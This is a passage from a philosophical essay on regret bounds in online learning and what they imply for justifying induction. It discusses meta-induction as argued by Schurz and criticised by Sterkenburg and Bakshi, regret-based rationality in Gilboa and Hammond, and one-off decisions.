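The optimal learner's regret is 0.75 on each of the eight sequences. In general, it guesses heads with the probability that heads would end up ahead if fair coins decided every round after the current one, with a tie counting as half. The table shows its next guess after seven heads in ten tosses.

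| Total rounds in the game | Probability of guessing heads in round 11 |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 |

No belief about the next toss explains these numbers. A Bayesian who wants to avoid mistakes always guesses heads if she thinks heads more likely, and will randomize only if she thinks its probability is exactly 1/2. A prior that makes the optimal plan a best reply must therefore treat the next toss as fair as long as either side can still win. A Bayesian with that prior is indifferent between all guesses, so her beliefs give her no reason to lean towards heads. The duality theorem gives the size of the unavoidable regret, but the worst-case prior does not determine how the learner should behave.

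Under logarithmic loss, minimizing guaranteed regret does produce coherent forecasts, because announcing a set of probabilities minimizes the expected loss under them. Suppose a forecaster predicts two tosses of a coin, and her regret is her loss minus that of the best fixed bias in hindsight. The lowest regret she can guarantee is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. To achieve it, she assigns probability 0.4 to two heads, 0.4 to two tails, and 0.1 to each mixed sequence. After one head she forecasts another with probability 0.8, as a Bayesian with this prior would. But if the game has three tosses, the optimal forecast after one head is 0.795. The prior depends on the length of the game, so it is hard to regard it as an opinion about the coin.

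Abernethy and colleagues relate this difference to how fast regret grows. If the loss is curved enough that the best reply is unique and shifts only slightly when the probabilities change slightly, regret grows at most as log T. Ties between best replies allow it to grow as √T. Their proof of these bounds does not construct a strategy, so a learner still needs an algorithm to achieve them.

### Following the best method so far

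David Hume argued that experience can't justify the expectation that the future will resemble the past, because any argument from experience already relies on it. Hans Reichenbach defended induction more modestly, arguing that if the frequency of an event has a limit, a person who extrapolates the observed frequency will find it, and if there is no limit, no method will succeed. The second claim is false, since a clairvoyant could predict a sequence whose frequencies never settle. Reichenbach answered that a person using induction would notice the clairvoyant's success, but he gave no method for exploiting it.

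Gerhard Schurz, in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*, uses regret bounds to support meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of competing methods. It is a theorem that a meta-inductivist who weights methods by their past success does nearly as well as the best accessible method in every possible world. The theorem assumes nothing about nature. Science, or ordinary induction from events, has the best record so far, so meta-induction now favours it.

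Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, thinks the argument goes a long way but needs more than Schurz claims. A meta-inductivist can give science more weight than any rival and still not follow it. If science has weight 1 and each of a thousand rivals has weight 0.01, the rivals together hold ten elevenths of the total and can outvote it. The argument therefore needs science to be far ahead of its rivals, which is a strong empirical claim. Even then, it justifies following science only for now, because the theorem compares the meta-inductivist's losses with those of the methods in the pool and does not imply that the leader will stay ahead. If astrology began to outperform physics tomorrow, a meta-inductivist would in time switch to astrology. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, replies that a meta-inductive method can also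 support general conclusions.

A guarantee relative to a poor pool of methods has little value, and people keep inventing new methods. Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, argues that the theorem must therefore hold for an expanding pool. *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) extends it to pools that grow less than exponentially with time. The bound for exponential weights, which is √(ln N / 2T) per round for N methods and T rounds, shows why this is the natural limit. If N = T², the bound falls to 0.03 after 10,000 rounds, but if N doubles every round, it stays at 0.59.

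Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, accepts the theorem but disputes the second step. For any inductive method there are others that have made the same predictions so far and will depart from it later, such as "predict what science predicts until tomorrow, and the opposite from then on". Their records are identical, so meta-induction can't rank one above the other. With equal weights, a thousand such methods that all depart from science tomorrow would outweigh it. The regret bound would still hold, and if those methods were wrong they would soon lose their weight, but that doesn't help with tomorrow's prediction. A meta-inductivist could give them little weight from the start, but she would then need a reason to expect regularities to continue, which the argument was supposed to provide.

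Bakshi also asks how to identify the inductive method whose record is so good. Schurz and Paul Thorn had suggested adopting John Norton's view that background facts in each field determine which inferences are sound. Bakshi objects that this view and meta-induction can disagree. Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. On Norton's view, a fact about crystals made this inference sound immediately, but the inference had no record of success for a meta-inductivist to follow.

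### Regret about axioms and regret about consequences

In 2015, the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed letting people judge for themselves whether their behaviour is irrational. Hammond (2022) quotes his definition in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*. Behaviour is irrational for a person if, after seeing an analysis of her choices, she wishes she had decided differently or would do so in similar cases in future. Someone who learns that her choices violate transitivity and feels no embarrassment is not irrational by this definition.

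The same test applies to learners. The drivers who pay a useless fee every day have no regret in the technical sense, but they would surely stop paying once someone pointed out that the fee was useless. A user of exponential weights who goes without an umbrella on thousands of wet mornings would probably wish for a rule that gives less weight to old data. A person who randomizes against a clever opponent may see nothing to correct, although no coherent agent needs to randomize.

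Under Gilboa's definition, the deluded student can also count as rational, because he could hear the whole analysis and still blame his professors. The result also depends heavily on what the analysis may include. If it may include computing a remote digit of pi, almost anyone who bet on that digit would wish to have bet differently. A finite reasoner can meet the definition if the analysis is limited to reasoning that was within her reach at the time.

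Hammond keeps the idea of regret but applies it to consequences. He starts with Savage's example of a man about to buy a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling to him, but he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would not pay $93.85 for a radio. The two situations offer the same final outcomes, so no single ranking of outcomes can explain both choices.

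Hammond generalizes this to every finite decision tree, including trees with chance events. Suppose a coin toss gives a person a fixed prize after heads and a choice between x and y after tails. The possible consequences are the same whether he decides before or after the toss, so if he would take x after tails, he should plan to take x beforehand. This requirement is the independence axiom. Hammond calls a family of pairwise rankings prerational if it can explain behaviour in all such trees as avoiding consequences that the person could have known he would regret. He proves that the rankings are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. With continuity and some further conditions, the person maximizes expected utility and gives every possible state a positive probability. This rules out the student's certainty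 but allows odds of 10^100 to one.

This is a strong argument against anyone who rejects the axioms but doesn't want the layout of a decision to affect its outcome. Savage's minimax regret rule doesn't meet this requirement, because it can choose from three acts one that it ranks below each of the others in pairwise comparisons. But Hammond gives little argument for completeness. He assumes that people who face two options always find at least one that they wouldn't regret, on the ground that abstaining is also a choice. His theorem also covers only decision trees that the person can survey in full, and he sets aside unforeseen consequences that lie outside the person's model. Regret bounds cover some of these consequences, since they hold for sequences that the learner never considered, so a finite reasoner can want both a regret bound and choices that don't depend on a decision's layout.

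### A decision made once

Guarantees over many rounds give almost no help to someone who must decide once. If she has to guess the result of a single coin toss, guessing at random gives her the lowest worst-case regret, which is 1/2. A long record doesn't help by itself either, because a learner with a regret of 59 after 10,000 rounds can do anything in round 10,001 and raise its regret by at most 1. Sterkenburg notes that if long-run success were enough to justify a strategy's predictions, every prediction in every round would be justified. He argues that explicit short-run bounds remove this difficulty, and that the plan with the lowest worst-case regret gives the best-justified prediction. That plan is unique in coin guessing, but the table above shows that its predictions after seven heads in ten tosses range from certainty to nearly even odds, depending on how many rounds will follow.

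The record becomes useful under the stronger assumption that the 10,000 past cases and the new one are independent draws from the same source. The decision maker picks one past round at random and applies the probabilities that the learner used in that round. Her expected loss on the new case then equals the learner's average expected loss, which exceeds that of the better of two experts by at most 0.006. This gives her a guarantee for a single decision, but it requires the kind of stability assumption that regret bounds were designed to avoid.

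She could also treat the important decisions of her life as the rounds of one game. With 50 decisions of equal stakes and ten rules to choose among, the regret bound is 7.6, or 0.15 per decision. If one decision has a hundred times the stake of each of the others, the bound is about 1.08 times that stake, which is more than she could lose on that decision.

For a single decision, the axioms exclude only dominated acts, as the complete class theorem implies. Coherence still seems to have the advantage here, because a person with a prior always has an answer, but the person must first choose the prior. In Savage's omelet problem, each of the cook's three acts is best for some probability that the egg is rotten, so all three are open to him until he settles on a number. If he bases that number on the share of rotten eggs in earlier boxes, he relies on a series of similar cases, as a performance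 guarantee does.
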